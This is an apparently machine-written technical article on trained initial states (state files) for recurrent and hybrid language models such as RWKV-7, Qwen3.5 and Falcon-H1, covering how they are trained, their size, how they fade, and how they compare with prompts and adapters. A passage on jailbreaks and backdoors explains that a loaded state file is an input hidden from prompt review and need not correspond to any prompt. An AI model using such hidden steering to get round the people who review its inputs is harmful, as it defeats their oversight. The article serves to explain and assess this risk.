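# Trained Initial States in Recurrent Language Models as Steering Tools and Security Risks

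## Recurrent language models and the initial state

A recurrent language model reads and writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and carries a fixed-size block of numbers, called its recurrent state, from each token to the next. Before the first token, this state is normally all zeros. Since 2024, users of some open models have been able to start instead from a state that was trained on example texts and saved as a file. Loading such a state file changes the model's answers without changing the model itself or the words of the prompt.

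The RWKV project, which develops a family of open recurrent models, distributes several of these files. It describes one as biasing replies towards classical Chinese. If two people downloaded the same RWKV model and typed the same question in Chinese, the records of what they typed would be identical. But the person who started from zeros would get an ordinary reply, while the person who had loaded the file would get one closer to classical Chinese.

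This is a demonstration more than an experiment. RWKV's sample chat program also makes word choice less random whenever it loads a state file, so the file may not account for the whole difference. *S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison using Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team with about four billion parameters. The model always chose its most likely next token, which removed random sampling. In one run, it solved 27 programming problems from a trained state that it had failed from a zero state. In 23 of the 27, the two answers differed at the first character. Graphics chips do not repeat their arithmetic perfectly, but Young estimates that this changes scores by about 2 percentage points, far too little to explain the result.

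### How a model looks back

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The layers transform the vector using weights, which are numbers that the developer fixed in training. Some layers must also bring in information from earlier tokens, or the model could not relate the words in a sentence to each other.

Most language models use attention for this. For every token, an attention layer computes a key and a value, roughly a label and the content filed under it. It also computes a query, compares it with the keys of earlier tokens, and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. The layer stores all keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Raschka's *hybrid attention*, an explainer on model architectures, describes two drawbacks. The computation needed to compare all positions in a long prompt grows with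 the square of the prompt's length, and the cache grows with every token.

A recurrent layer keeps no such record. It has only its state, which stays the same size after ten tokens or ten thousand, and it updates that state at each token by a rule of this general form:

new state = gated old state + new information

or, with t counting the tokens,

Sₜ = gₜ · Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here g is the gate, the factor that sets how much of the old state is kept, and u is the current token's contribution. In most recent designs the gate depends on the input, so some tokens erase more of the state than others. The layer then reads the new state to produce its output.

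A simple example shows why the starting value matters. Suppose the state is a single number, and each token multiplies it by a gate of 0.9 and then adds 1. Starting from 0, the state is 1 after one token and 1.9 after two. Starting from 2, it is 2.8 and then 3.52. The gap between the two runs shrinks from 2 to 1.8 to 1.62, but each output is still computed from a different state in each run. How fast the gap closes in a real model depends on its gates.

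A hybrid model combines recurrent layers with attention layers. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, whereas Falcon-H1, another open family, runs recurrence and attention in parallel within every layer. A state file for a hybrid replaces only the recurrent part's starting values. This still affects the attention layers, because they compute their keys and values from vectors that the recurrent layers have already altered.

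### From vectors to matrices

Older recurrent language models kept their state as vectors. RWKV-4, released in 2023, held five numbers per layer for each unit of the model's width, which is the length of the vector that represents a token. From RWKV-5 on, the state was a set of 64 × 64 matrices, with 66 numbers per layer for each unit of width. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 2,560, the state grew from about 410,000 numbers to 5.4 million.

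A matrix also stores a different kind of thing. When a layer multiplies a value vector by a key vector in the right way (mathematicians call this an outer product), it gets a matrix that acts as a small lookup table: present the key again, and the value comes back. The layer can add many such tables together in one state, although they begin to blur into each other as the state fills up. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, works this way. Young gives its update as

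Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

where k is the key, v the value, and I the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The gate α, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole old state. The bracket then erases part of whatever the state held under the current key, and the last term writes the new value there. The strength of both the erasing and the writing is β. Mamba-2, the recurrent layer in Falcon-H1, has a single gate for the matrix and no erasure by key. RWKV-7 gives each channel of the key its own gate, with values between roughly 0.55 and 1, and adds a more flexible version of the erasing step.

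Mamba-1, the predecessor of Mamba-2, has a state whose 16 dimensions evolve separately, with no interaction between features. Young suspects that this leaves too little room for a trained initial state to have much effect, and that the method works because of full matrices. Young bases this hypothesis on a comparison of results across papers and did not run the experiment on Mamba-1.

### Why the state starts at zero

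If S₀ is zero, the first term of the Gated DeltaNet formula disappears at the first token, leaving S₁ = β₁v₁k₁ᵀ. The model's weights then compute everything in the state from the text. A zero state stores nothing, so it is the natural choice for a model that has not processed any text. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2025) sets the initial state to zero in its definition of the model.

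The initial state S₀ does not have to be zero, because the update accepts any matrix of the right shape. After the first token, the layer runs as usual, with the starting value mixed into its state. State tuning learns S₀ by gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure that developers use to train models, and leaves every weight unchanged.

There is some evidence that RWKV-7 is sensitive to how a sequence begins, even without a trained state. Peng and colleagues noticed that scores on a word-prediction test changed a great deal when they put an end-of-text marker before the passage. On 142 passages in which the answer was the first word and did not occur again before the end, the marker raised the accuracy of the smallest RWKV-7 model from 9.2% to 36.6%, and of the next size up from 28.9% to 48.6%. A small attention-based Qwen2.5 model went from 47.9% to 54.9%, a change that was not statistically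 significant. Peng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that recurrent models need a proper starting state. The result makes it less surprising that the starting state matters, but it is little evidence of how far a trained state could move a model, because these passages showed the largest effect and the marker is an ordinary token, not a learned matrix.

### Other ways to change a model's behaviour

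The usual way to steer a language model is with a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The system prompt is the part that a service's operator writes to set rules or tone, often out of the user's sight. Both are made of words that anyone with access can read.

A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors placed before the input's token embeddings. These vectors need not correspond to any token in the vocabulary. Prefix tuning extends the idea by learning such vectors for every layer of the model. In an attention layer, they act as extra keys and values that the input tokens can attend to.

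A LoRA adapter changes the weights instead. It is a small file that holds two narrow matrices for each selected weight matrix, and the software adds their product to the original. A change that can be written as such a product is called "low-rank". Adapters remain in everyday use. Raschka (2026) lists one in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that specialises a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for coding agents.

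Like a soft prompt, a state file acts before the first token and contains no text, and RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* calls state tuning "the most thorough prompt tuning". It also resembles an adapter in that people can share it as a separate file for one particular base model. RWKV's sample program can use a state file in place of a prompt. The program first feeds the model a short written greeting between a user and an assistant, unless a state file is provided, in which case it skips the greeting and starts from the loaded state.

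A jailbreak is anything that makes a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input. In prompt review, a person or a text classifier checks the words that go into a model. If the model's state starts at zero, those words and the weights completely determine the state, so a reviewer who trusts the weights can see everything else that shapes the answer. Loading a state file adds an input that this reviewer does not see. The person typing may not see it either. RWKV's *Ai00 Inference* describes a server program in which the path to the state file is set in a configuration file, outside the conversation.

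### How big a state is

Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers, of which 24 are recurrent. Each recurrent layer holds 32 matrices of 128 × 128 numbers:

32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 numbers per layer

24 × 524,288 = 12,582,912 numbers in all

At four bytes per number, this comes to about 50.3 MB. Young's figure of roughly 48 MB is the same amount in the binary units that many computers use.

The RWKV-7 model with 2.9 billion parameters has 32 layers and a width of 2,560. Peng and colleagues use a head size of 64 throughout, which means that each layer splits its width into 2,560 / 64 = 40 heads, each with its own 64 × 64 matrix:

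40 × 64 × 64 = 163,840 numbers per layer

32 × 163,840 = 5,242,880 numbers in all

At four bytes each, these numbers take up about 21 MB. Each layer also has two vectors that hold the previous token's representation, which add another 163,840 numbers across the model. RWKV's sample program leaves these vectors at zero and loads only the matrices from the file.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Numbers in the state | Size at 4 bytes each | Relative to model's parameters |
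|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 2.9B | 32 | 5.2 million | 21 MB | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24 | 12.6 million | 50 MB | 0.3% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 44 | 34.6 million | 138 MB | 0.5% |

The layout of the recurrent layers determines the size of the state, which need not grow with the model. For example, the state has as many numbers in Qwen3.5-9B as in the 4B version.

A state of five or twelve million numbers has a lot of room compared with a written prompt. Peng and colleagues trained a two-layer RWKV-7 with only 8,192 state numbers to memorise pairs of keys and values. It recalled about 73% of 256 pairs, which they convert into 0.547 bits per state number. At that density, the state of the 2.9B model would hold some 2.9 million bits, or about 360 kilobytes, the length of a short novel in plain text. This is a loose extrapolation from a tiny model trained only for recall, and room in the state doesn't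 guarantee that the model will act on what is stored there. Still, a one-sentence instruction needs only a few hundred bits, so if state files turn out to be unable to carry instructions, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

### Which models have recurrent layers in late 2026

Only a model with recurrent layers can use a state file, because a model built on attention alone, such as Qwen2.5, has no recurrent state to initialise. A few years ago, this would have limited state files to RWKV and a handful of research models, but several of the main open families now include models with recurrent layers.

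Qwen is the most prominent example. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) dates Qwen3.5 to February 2026. The newest release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out at the start of December, and Qwen's model card describes its architecture as "a hybrid of linear attention and sparse attention". Despite its name, a linear attention layer can run as a recurrent network with constant memory, as Peng and colleagues explain, so it has a state like the ones above. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), an August preview of the Qwen4 architecture used Gated DeltaNet for the linear attention. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) notes that Alibaba designed the model for local deployment, which matters here because loading a state file requires control over the program that runs the model.

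Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers by Raschka's count. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, also has 69 recurrent layers, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses the same type of recurrent layer. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet layers, and Granite and Nemotron, which use Mamba layers. RWKV uses no attention layers and is still under development; HaloWang's *RWKV Weights* lists files made from checkpoints of 30 September 2026.

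A model must have a recurrent state before anyone can train a starting value for it, but having one does not mean that anyone has trained a useful starting value. Young's experiments cover Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters and one Falcon-H1 model, all much smaller than the largest hybrid models now available.

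## How an initial state is trained

Training an initial state requires example prompts, the completions the model should produce for them, and a graphics card that can run the model with memory to spare.

### One step of training

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program loads the current initial state into every recurrent layer. On the first step this is all zeros, so the model starts out behaving as usual.
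2. The model processes an example, first the prompt and then the completion.
3. For each token of the completion, the program takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token and computes its negative logarithm. The average of these values is the cross-entropy loss. It is zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%.
4. The program computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each number in the initial state were slightly larger.
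5. An optimiser moves each number a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

The loss excludes the prompt because the user will supply it, so the state does not need to learn to predict it. Backpropagation passes through every token and layer, including the weights, but training updates only the initial state.

In the earlier example, the state is a single number, the gate is 0.9 and the token adds 1. From a starting value of 0, the state after one token is 1. If the right output is 1.9, the squared-error loss is 0.81. The gradient with respect to the starting value is 2 × (1 − 1.9) × 0.9 = −1.62. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.1, the starting value moves from 0 to 0.162, the output rises to about 1.15, and the loss falls to 0.57. Further steps bring the starting value towards 1, which gives the right output of 1.9.

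The factor of 0.9 in that gradient is the gate. Each additional token between the start and the error multiplies the gradient by another gate, so after 50 tokens only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, would remain along this direct route. In a long example, the early tokens of the completion can therefore affect the trained initial state much more than the late ones.

### The S₀ tuning objective

Young writes the quantity to minimise as

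L(S₀) = (1/N) Σᵢ CE(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; αS₀)) + λ Σₗ ‖S₀⁽ˡ⁾‖²

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ its completion, N the number of examples, and CE the cross-entropy loss. The function f is the frozen model, which starts from the initial state multiplied by a scale factor α. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the initial state, across all recurrent layers l, multiplied by a small constant λ. It penalises large values, so training moves a number away from zero only if doing so improves the predictions enough.

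Young built the training examples from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. The unmodified model attempted the first 80 problems, and Young kept at most one passing solution for each, which left about 48. Because the model wrote these solutions itself, rather than a person or a larger model, training on them raises the probability of answers it could already produce at least some of the time.

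The run took 20 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.0005. It lasted about three minutes on one Nvidia A10G with 24 GB of memory. Young lists a batch size of one example, so the run would have used at most 20 of the 48 solutions. But the formula averages over all 48 at every step, and the description is consistent with either method.

The scale factor α was 0.07 for Qwen3.5 and 0.65 for Falcon-H1. On Qwen3.5, any value from 0.03 to 0.15 worked about equally well. A rough calculation suggests that α mostly determines how far the state can move in a short run. Adam rescales gradients so that each trained number moves by about the learning rate per step, regardless of the gradient's size. In 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, a number can reach about 0.02. After scaling by α, the model receives at most about 0.0014 on Qwen3.5 and 0.013 on Falcon-H1.

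The penalty matters even at these sizes. If all 12.6 million numbers in Qwen3.5-4B's initial state reached the limit of 0.02, the penalty would be 12.6 million × 0.02² × 0.0005, or about 2.5. A cross-entropy of 2.5 corresponds to giving the correct tokens a probability of around 8%, much lower than one would expect from a model on solutions it wrote itself. Most numbers in the trained state are therefore probably well below the limit.

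### The RWKV community's recipe

RWKV's instructions for state tuning use RWKV-PEFT, a community program for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls to 0.0001, which is the recommended maximum for other kinds of fine-tuning. Examples should be as short as possible, with a suggested starting length of 512 tokens. The program trains for five rounds of 1,000 steps by default, but the sample configuration uses four rounds of 300. Both settings use far more steps than Young's 20, and the starting learning rate is ten times Young's.

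RWKV also lists the graphics memory that training needs, measured on examples of 1,024 tokens processed one at a time. Storing the frozen weights at lower precision reduces it:

| Base model | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 0.1B | 2.6 GB | 2.4 GB | 2.5 GB |
| RWKV-7 0.4B | 3.1 GB | 2.9 GB | 2.8 GB |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 5.3 GB | 4.1 GB | 3.7 GB |
| RWKV-7 2.9B | 8.2 GB | 5.7 GB | 4.7 GB |
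| RWKV-6 7B | 17.8 GB | 11.9 GB | 8.5 GB |

The weights of the 2.9B model take up 5.8 GB at two bytes each, leaving 2.4 GB for everything else. The state, its gradient and Adam's two running averages together need less than 0.1 GB of that. Most of the rest is presumably intermediate results that the program keeps for the backward calculation, and these take up more memory when the examples are longer. An ordinary gaming card is enough to train a state for any of the RWKV-7 models in the table.

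There is no agreement on the learning rate. BlinkDL, who started RWKV, published an earlier recipe alongside the main code. In a March 2025 copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the rate falls from 1 to 0.01, with the comment "yes, use very high LR". That version needed as much memory as training the whole model. For Mamba models, *State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) tried a range of rates on each task and settled on values between 0.0002 and 0.004, so RWKV's statement that state tuning "requires a very high learning rate" doesn't hold for every recurrent model. The highest of these rates is 5,000 times the lowest. Some of this gap must come from differences in architecture and number of steps, but it also suggests that people have found settings by trial and error.

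### Why a learned prefix can only change the initial state

The other way to influence a model before it reaches the user's text is to put something in front of that text. Kang and colleagues show that, in a state-space layer, this can do nothing that a change to the initial state could not do. State-space layers are the family of recurrent layers that includes Mamba. The simplest version has fixed matrices A, B and C:

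hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Here x is the input, h the state and y the output. A plays the part of the gate. Applying the first line repeatedly gives the state after t tokens:

hₜ = Aᵗh₀ + Aᵗ⁻¹Bx₁ + … + ABxₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

Now set h₀ to zero and put V learned vectors p₁ to p_V in front of the text. By the same formula, when the layer has processed the last of them, its state is

h_prefix = Aⱽ⁻¹Bp₁ + … + ABp_V₋₁ + Bp_V

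The text then begins from this state, and after t tokens of text the layer has

hₜ = Aᵗh_prefix + Aᵗ⁻¹Bx₁ + … + ABxₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

This is exactly what the layer would compute with no prefix and an initial state of h_prefix. The learned prefix vectors affect the text only through h_prefix, so training the initial state directly is at least as expressive as training a prefix.

*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (Galim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prefix can reproduce every initial state only if it has at least as many vectors as each channel of the state has dimensions. The dimensions within a channel must also decay at different rates, and the input must reach all of them.

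An example with a two-number state shows why. At each step, the first number keeps 0.9 of its value, the second keeps 0.5, and the input is added to both. A prefix of one input p leaves the state at (p, p), so the two numbers are always equal. A prefix of two inputs, p₁ then p₂, leaves it at (0.9p₁ + p₂, 0.5p₁ + p₂), which can be any pair of numbers. For example, reaching (1, 0) requires p₁ = 2.5 and p₂ = −1.25.

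Galim and colleagues compared initial-state tuning with prefix tuning on seven language-understanding tasks. Initial-state tuning did better on five and worse on two, so its greater expressiveness does not guarantee that it trains better.

### States that no text would produce

The proofs cover a simple layer with fixed matrices, but the first half of the argument extends to Mamba, RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet, where the gates depend on the input. A recurrent layer can access earlier tokens only through its stored state, so loading the state a prompt produces from a file has the same effect on later tokens as processing the prompt. In a purely recurrent model, state tuning could therefore in principle reach the state produced by any system prompt.

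A small exception is that a file holding only the state matrices can't reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, because it leaves out other stored vectors. In RWKV-7, these are the previous-token vectors. In Mamba, they would be the last few tokens' vectors, which each layer stores for a short convolution, an operation that blends neighbouring tokens. The omission directly affects only the first few tokens after the prompt, but the layers then write its effects into their states.

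The number of possible texts limits which states a text prompt can produce. RWKV's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which is also the number of values a 16-bit number can take. If each of the 5.2 million numbers in the 2.9B model's state has 16 bits, there are more possible states than texts of fewer than 5.2 million tokens, so most states match no text of practical length. Soft prompts are less restricted than text because their vectors can take values that belong to no token.

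A short prompt also limits the rank of a Gated DeltaNet matrix, which is the number of independent patterns the matrix contains. The matrix starts at zero and each token adds one outer product, so after ten tokens its rank is at most ten. Gradient descent can change all 128 possible patterns at once.

We can't infer much about the model's behaviour from either limit. Most of the unreachable states would probably make the model produce nonsense, and others may have the same effect as an ordinary prompt. But the limits do mean that someone who receives a state file can't assume that any prompt would have produced it.

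In a hybrid model, a prompt sets the recurrent states and also fills the KV cache. A state file leaves the cache empty, so the eight attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B have no prompt tokens to attend to. If a system prompt contains a phone number, these layers can retrieve its digits from the cache, but with a state file the model would have to recover them from the recurrent states alone. A prompt can therefore have effects in a hybrid model that no initial state could reproduce, although the initial state can still take values that no prompt would produce.

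### Adding an offset at every token

In the state-space formula, the initial state reaches the output only after the layer has multiplied it by every gate so far. Kang and colleagues regard this as a weakness and propose state-offset tuning, which removes the gates from the term. If h′ is the learned value and ŷₜ the adjusted output, the two methods compare as follows:

Initial-state tuning: ŷₜ = yₜ + Cₜ(Aₜ · … · A₁)h′

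State-offset tuning: ŷₜ = yₜ + Cₜh′

With a constant gate of 0.9, the first method's direct contribution would fall to 12% of its initial size after 20 tokens, while the second's would not shrink. The layer adds h′ when it reads the state to compute its output but doesn't write h′ back into the state, so the offset cannot build up from token to token. Kang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to always keeping a learned token at the very end of the text as new tokens arrive. They also tested a smaller version that adds a constant directly to the output. On Mamba 1.4B, it trains 0.01% of the parameters instead of 0.23%.

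The disadvantage of an offset is that it adds work at every token. The offset that Young tested on Qwen3.5-4B has 12.6 million numbers, as many as the state. Using each one once per token adds only around 0.3% to the roughly four billion multiplications that the weights require, but the program also has to fetch the offset from memory each time, and someone has to modify the program to apply it. An initial state is set once, before the first token, and the unmodified model then runs at its normal speed. Training an offset took less time and memory than LoRA on Mamba 1.4B, where Kang and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds and 18.8 GB per batch, compared with 0.80 seconds and 23.0 GB for LoRA.

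### Enlarged states for RWKV-7

Liu, Li and Lin (2025), in *State Tuning*, use the name for a wider group of methods. Their standard version is the one described above, where the state starts at zero and is trained with a learning rate of 0.001. A second version enlarges the state. It compares each vector that the layer computes with a fixed set of 512 reference vectors, using a Gaussian kernel, which gives 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The 512 similarity scores replace the original vector, so each matrix in the state grows to 512 × 512, which has 64 times as many numbers as RWKV-7's usual 64 × 64 matrix. A fixed projection, such as a random one, then returns the output to its original size. The third version also trains a matrix that makes the similarity scores less correlated, which is meant to speed up training.

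These enlarged states are not state files in the sense used here, because a standard RWKV program cannot load them. The kernel and the projection also change what the layer computes at every token, even if the enlarged state starts at zero. Results from these methods therefore don't show the effect of the initial state alone.

A fourth version adjusts the state while RWKV-7 is answering, instead of training a reusable one. A 70-billion-parameter model produces its own step-by-step reasoning, and the method takes five gradient steps on the state per token so that RWKV-7's answer follows that reasoning.

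### Trained KV caches

Researchers can train the KV cache of an attention-only model in much the same way. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) freezes the model and uses gradient descent to learn the keys and values in a cache sized for a chosen number of tokens. The paper calls the result a cartridge and describes the process as essentially prefix tuning. Cartridges are intended for long documents. If many people ask questions about the same medical record, a small trained cache can replace the much larger one that the model would build by reading the whole record.

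Their first attempt was to train the cache to predict the document's text. The model could then recite the document perfectly with about a hundredth of the memory, but it became bad at answering other kinds of questions. They therefore had the model write conversations about pieces of the document and trained the cache on those. In this training, one copy of the model has the relevant piece of the document c in its prompt, while another has only the cache Z. The loss is

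L(Z) = Σᵢ D_KL( f(· | c, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ‖ f_Z(· | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) )

where x is the conversation and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second copy's probabilities for the next token are from the first's. With this method, cartridges matched the full document on difficult long-text benchmarks while using 38.6 times less memory. Nothing in the loss depends on attention, so someone could use it to train an initial state that imitates a written prompt.

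A cache must be initialized more carefully than a recurrent state, because training from random keys and values is unstable. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore start with the cache that the model computes for some real text. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, use the opening of the document itself, which cut the initial loss by more than half and the final loss by about 10%. The learning rates are again high. *Cartridges++* (2026) uses 0.02 for Qwen models, and also mixes general instructions into the training data so that the cache does not degrade answers unrelated to the document.

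Caches and states differ most when a user combines several of them. An attention layer can attend to any number of keys, so a program can load two cartridges side by side. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that this works even when the cartridges were not trained together. Hardalov and colleagues found the opposite on questions about 20 fictional patient records. Cartridges trained separately scored 73.6% when the program loaded only the right one, but 26.0% when it loaded all 20, below the 37.5% the model scored with no records. Training the cartridges together raised the score with all 20 loaded to 77.8%.

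Two state files can't sit side by side in this way, because each fills the same fixed block of numbers. A program would have to blend them. Some evidence suggests that blending can work for states that come from text. According to Young's summary, Pióro and colleagues' *State Soup* (2024) improved a Mamba model's performance by interpolating between states the model had produced by reading worked examples.

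### Earlier learned initial states

Researchers were already training the initial states of small recurrent networks along with the weights in the 1990s. The new approach is to freeze the weights of a large language model that has finished training, then train its initial state to specialise the model.

That practice seems to date from 2024. BlinkDL (2024), in *rwkv-6-misc*, linked to a collection of state-tuned RWKV files by early August. Young considers Lina-Speech, from the same year, the closest forerunner of S₀ tuning. It is a speech synthesiser that learns an initial state to imitate a particular voice. In 2025, Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier used state tuning on an RWKV model that fills gaps in pieces of music. Young reports that state tuning was competitive with small LoRA adapters there, although its results varied more from run to run.

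BlinkDL did not find a learned initial state useful when training RWKV models from scratch. BlinkDL's notes, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, advise developers to use LayerNorm, which rescales the vectors between layers, instead of the simpler RMSNorm. BlinkDL suspects that LayerNorm helps because it gives the model a better initial state, and adds that a trainable one was "useless when using LayerNorm". BlinkDL makes this remark in passing and gives no figures. One possible explanation is that LayerNorm normally adds a learned constant to each vector, which would let the weights supply a default starting point from the first token onwards.

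The same notes contain BlinkDL's instructions for state tuning, which are compatible with the previous point. When a model is trained from scratch, a single initial state has to suit every kind of text, and the weights can adapt to whatever it is. State tuning freezes the weights and usually uses examples of one kind, so training can store what the examples have in common only in the initial state.

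## How an initial state affects the text that follows

The gates shrink a trained initial state at every token. If that state still affects an answer hundreds of tokens later, either part of it remains despite the shrinking or the model has carried its early effects forward in some other way.

### How quickly it fades

After n tokens, the direct contribution of the initial state is

gₙ · … · g₂ · g₁ · S₀

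where g₁ is the gate at the first token. If every gate has the same value g, this is gⁿS₀. Small differences in g matter a great deal over a long text:

| Kept per token | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens | Left after 10,000 tokens | Tokens until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | almost nothing | almost nothing | 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | almost nothing | 69 |
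| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |

Real gates vary from head to head and from token to token. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, write the gate in Qwen3.5 as

αₜ = exp(−λ · δₜ)

where λ is a forgetting rate that each head learned in training and δₜ is a positive number that the head computes from the current token. Multiplying the gates adds up the δ values, so the share left after n tokens is exp(−λ(δ₁ + … + δₙ)). With λ = 0.01, 100 tokens with δ = 1 leave 37% of the initial state, and so does a single token with δ = 100. Two prompts of the same length can therefore leave very different amounts.

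Doubling λ squares the share of the state that remains, for example from 37% to about 14%. Mia and Amini doubled it in every recurrent head of three Qwen3.5 models, which then wrote 12–23% less reasoning on a set of maths problems, with no detected loss of accuracy. They didn't test trained initial states, but a state file made for the original model would fade about twice as fast in a model edited this way.

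Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, followed the first token's contribution through one layer of a Mamba-2 model. In three of the eight heads they plotted, more than 99.7% of it remained after 8,000 tokens, so an initial state in those heads would be almost intact after a prompt of that length. By contrast, *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) reports that in TENNs-LLM, a recurrent model for small devices, roughly the last 256 tokens of a 512-token passage dominate the state. The cutoff is the point at which 0.1% of a token's contribution remains, which corresponds to an average gate of about 0.973.

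Mamba also uses the information that its slow-forgetting channels retain. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) identifies channels with long memory. When an experiment kept the first fact in the input out of these channels, the model recalled early facts less well, and the drop was larger for longer inputs.

### What Gated DeltaNet erases

In Gated DeltaNet, erasure also shrinks the initial state, through the factor (I − βkkᵀ) in the update. The keys k in Qwen3.5 always have length 1, and β is between 0 and 1.

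Suppose an initial state holds one value under the key (1, 0) and another under (0, 1). A token with the key (1, 0) and β = 0.5 erases half of the first value and leaves the second unchanged. If the next token has the same key, only a quarter of the first value remains. The gate, by contrast, shrinks both values. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes this loss of selectivity as the tradeoff for being able to clear the memory. Because erasure can only remove more, Mia and Amini treat the product of the gates as an upper bound on how much of the initial state survives.

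If keys pointed in random directions in a 128-dimensional space and β were always 0.5, erasure alone would shrink an initial state to roughly 75% of its original size after 100 tokens and 5% after 1,000. Real keys are not random, however. Frequent tokens repeatedly write under similar keys, which quickly erases the part of the initial state stored under those keys. The parts stored under rarely used keys can last much longer.

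Some retrieval tests in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) are consistent with this. When the filler text was repetitive, a model with erasure but no gate retrieved the hidden item almost perfectly at every length tested, presumably because repetitive text writes under the same few keys and leaves content under other keys unchanged. Mamba-2, which has a gate but no erasure, did much worse beyond about 2,000 tokens. With real essays as filler, the model without a gate performed poorly at longer lengths because nothing cleared the accumulated content.

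### How the model reads what is left

A recurrent layer reads its state with a query, a vector that it computes from the current token. In Gated DeltaNet, the result is the state multiplied by the query, Sq. If the initial state is a single association, S₀ = vkᵀ, then reading it gives

S₀q = v(k · q)

The number k · q measures how well the query matches the key. It is large when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The same initial state can therefore strongly affect one prompt and barely affect another, even if both are the same length and neither has erased any of that state.

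Qwen models rescale the output of each head to a standard size, so the initial state's effect depends on its share of the output rather than its absolute size. If the gate is 0.99, each token writes as much as the initial state originally held, and the query matches everything equally well, then the initial state accounts for only about 0.6% of the output after 100 tokens. But if the query matches something in the initial state and almost nothing that the text has added, the little that remains of the initial state can still make up most of that head's output.

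Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what a recurrent state can do on its own. They had hybrid models process a short context, such as an instruction to answer only in French. Then they kept either the recurrent state or the KV cache, discarded the other, and asked a question. Qwen3.5-4B scored as follows:

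| Task | Both kept | Only the state kept | Only the KV cache kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a small dictionary | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Find a list item by its position | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Answer in the requested language | 97% | 70% | 1% |
| Answer in the style of a described persona | 69% | 49% | 14% |

Keeping only the state leaves the recurrent layers filled and the attention layers empty, just as loading a state file does. A state can evidently carry an instruction about the language or style of a reply, but it could not carry the dictionary, at least in a form that the model could look things up in. With only the cache, the models could often name the language that the instruction had asked for, but they usually went on answering in English.

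Removing half of a model's memory puts it in an unusual condition that could distort the results, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. In the Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, the cache determined the dictionary value in every answer and the state determined the language. The separation was weaker in some other models, such as Falcon-H1-34B, where only about 72% of answers fit this pattern. All these questions came directly after the context and the replies were short, so the tests don't show how long a state can control the language of a conversation.

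The state also seems to store meanings more than exact words. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B was asked whether "sleep" had been on the list. With only the state, it wrongly answered yes for related words 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated ones. Similar queries for related words could explain this, since a query for one word would then read part of what the layer had stored for the others.

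Software can completely hide the effect of an initial state. Afendulev and colleagues warn that most public code for hybrid models uses a restored state only when the program feeds in one token at a time. If the program feeds in a whole question at once, the layers start from zero without warning. In one model, the restored state did not change the output at all until they corrected this. Anyone who loads a state and sees no effect should check for this problem before concluding that the state is inactive.

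### A formula for the change in one word's score

Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, a paper about breaking a layer's updates into simple components, gives a formula for how much a small change to a Gated DeltaNet state alters one token's logit. If the change to the state is vwᵀ, then

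change in logit ≈ G × (w · q) × (v · e)

The first factor, G, is the product of the gates since the change. The second is the match between the current query q and the key direction w. The third is the match between the value direction v and the token's output embedding e, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. If any of the three is close to zero, the change has almost no effect on that token.

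Young derived the formula for changes made partway through a text, but the derivation also applies to changes made at the start. Each head's 128 × 128 initial state is a sum of at most 128 matrices of the form vwᵀ, and its effect is the sum of their effects.

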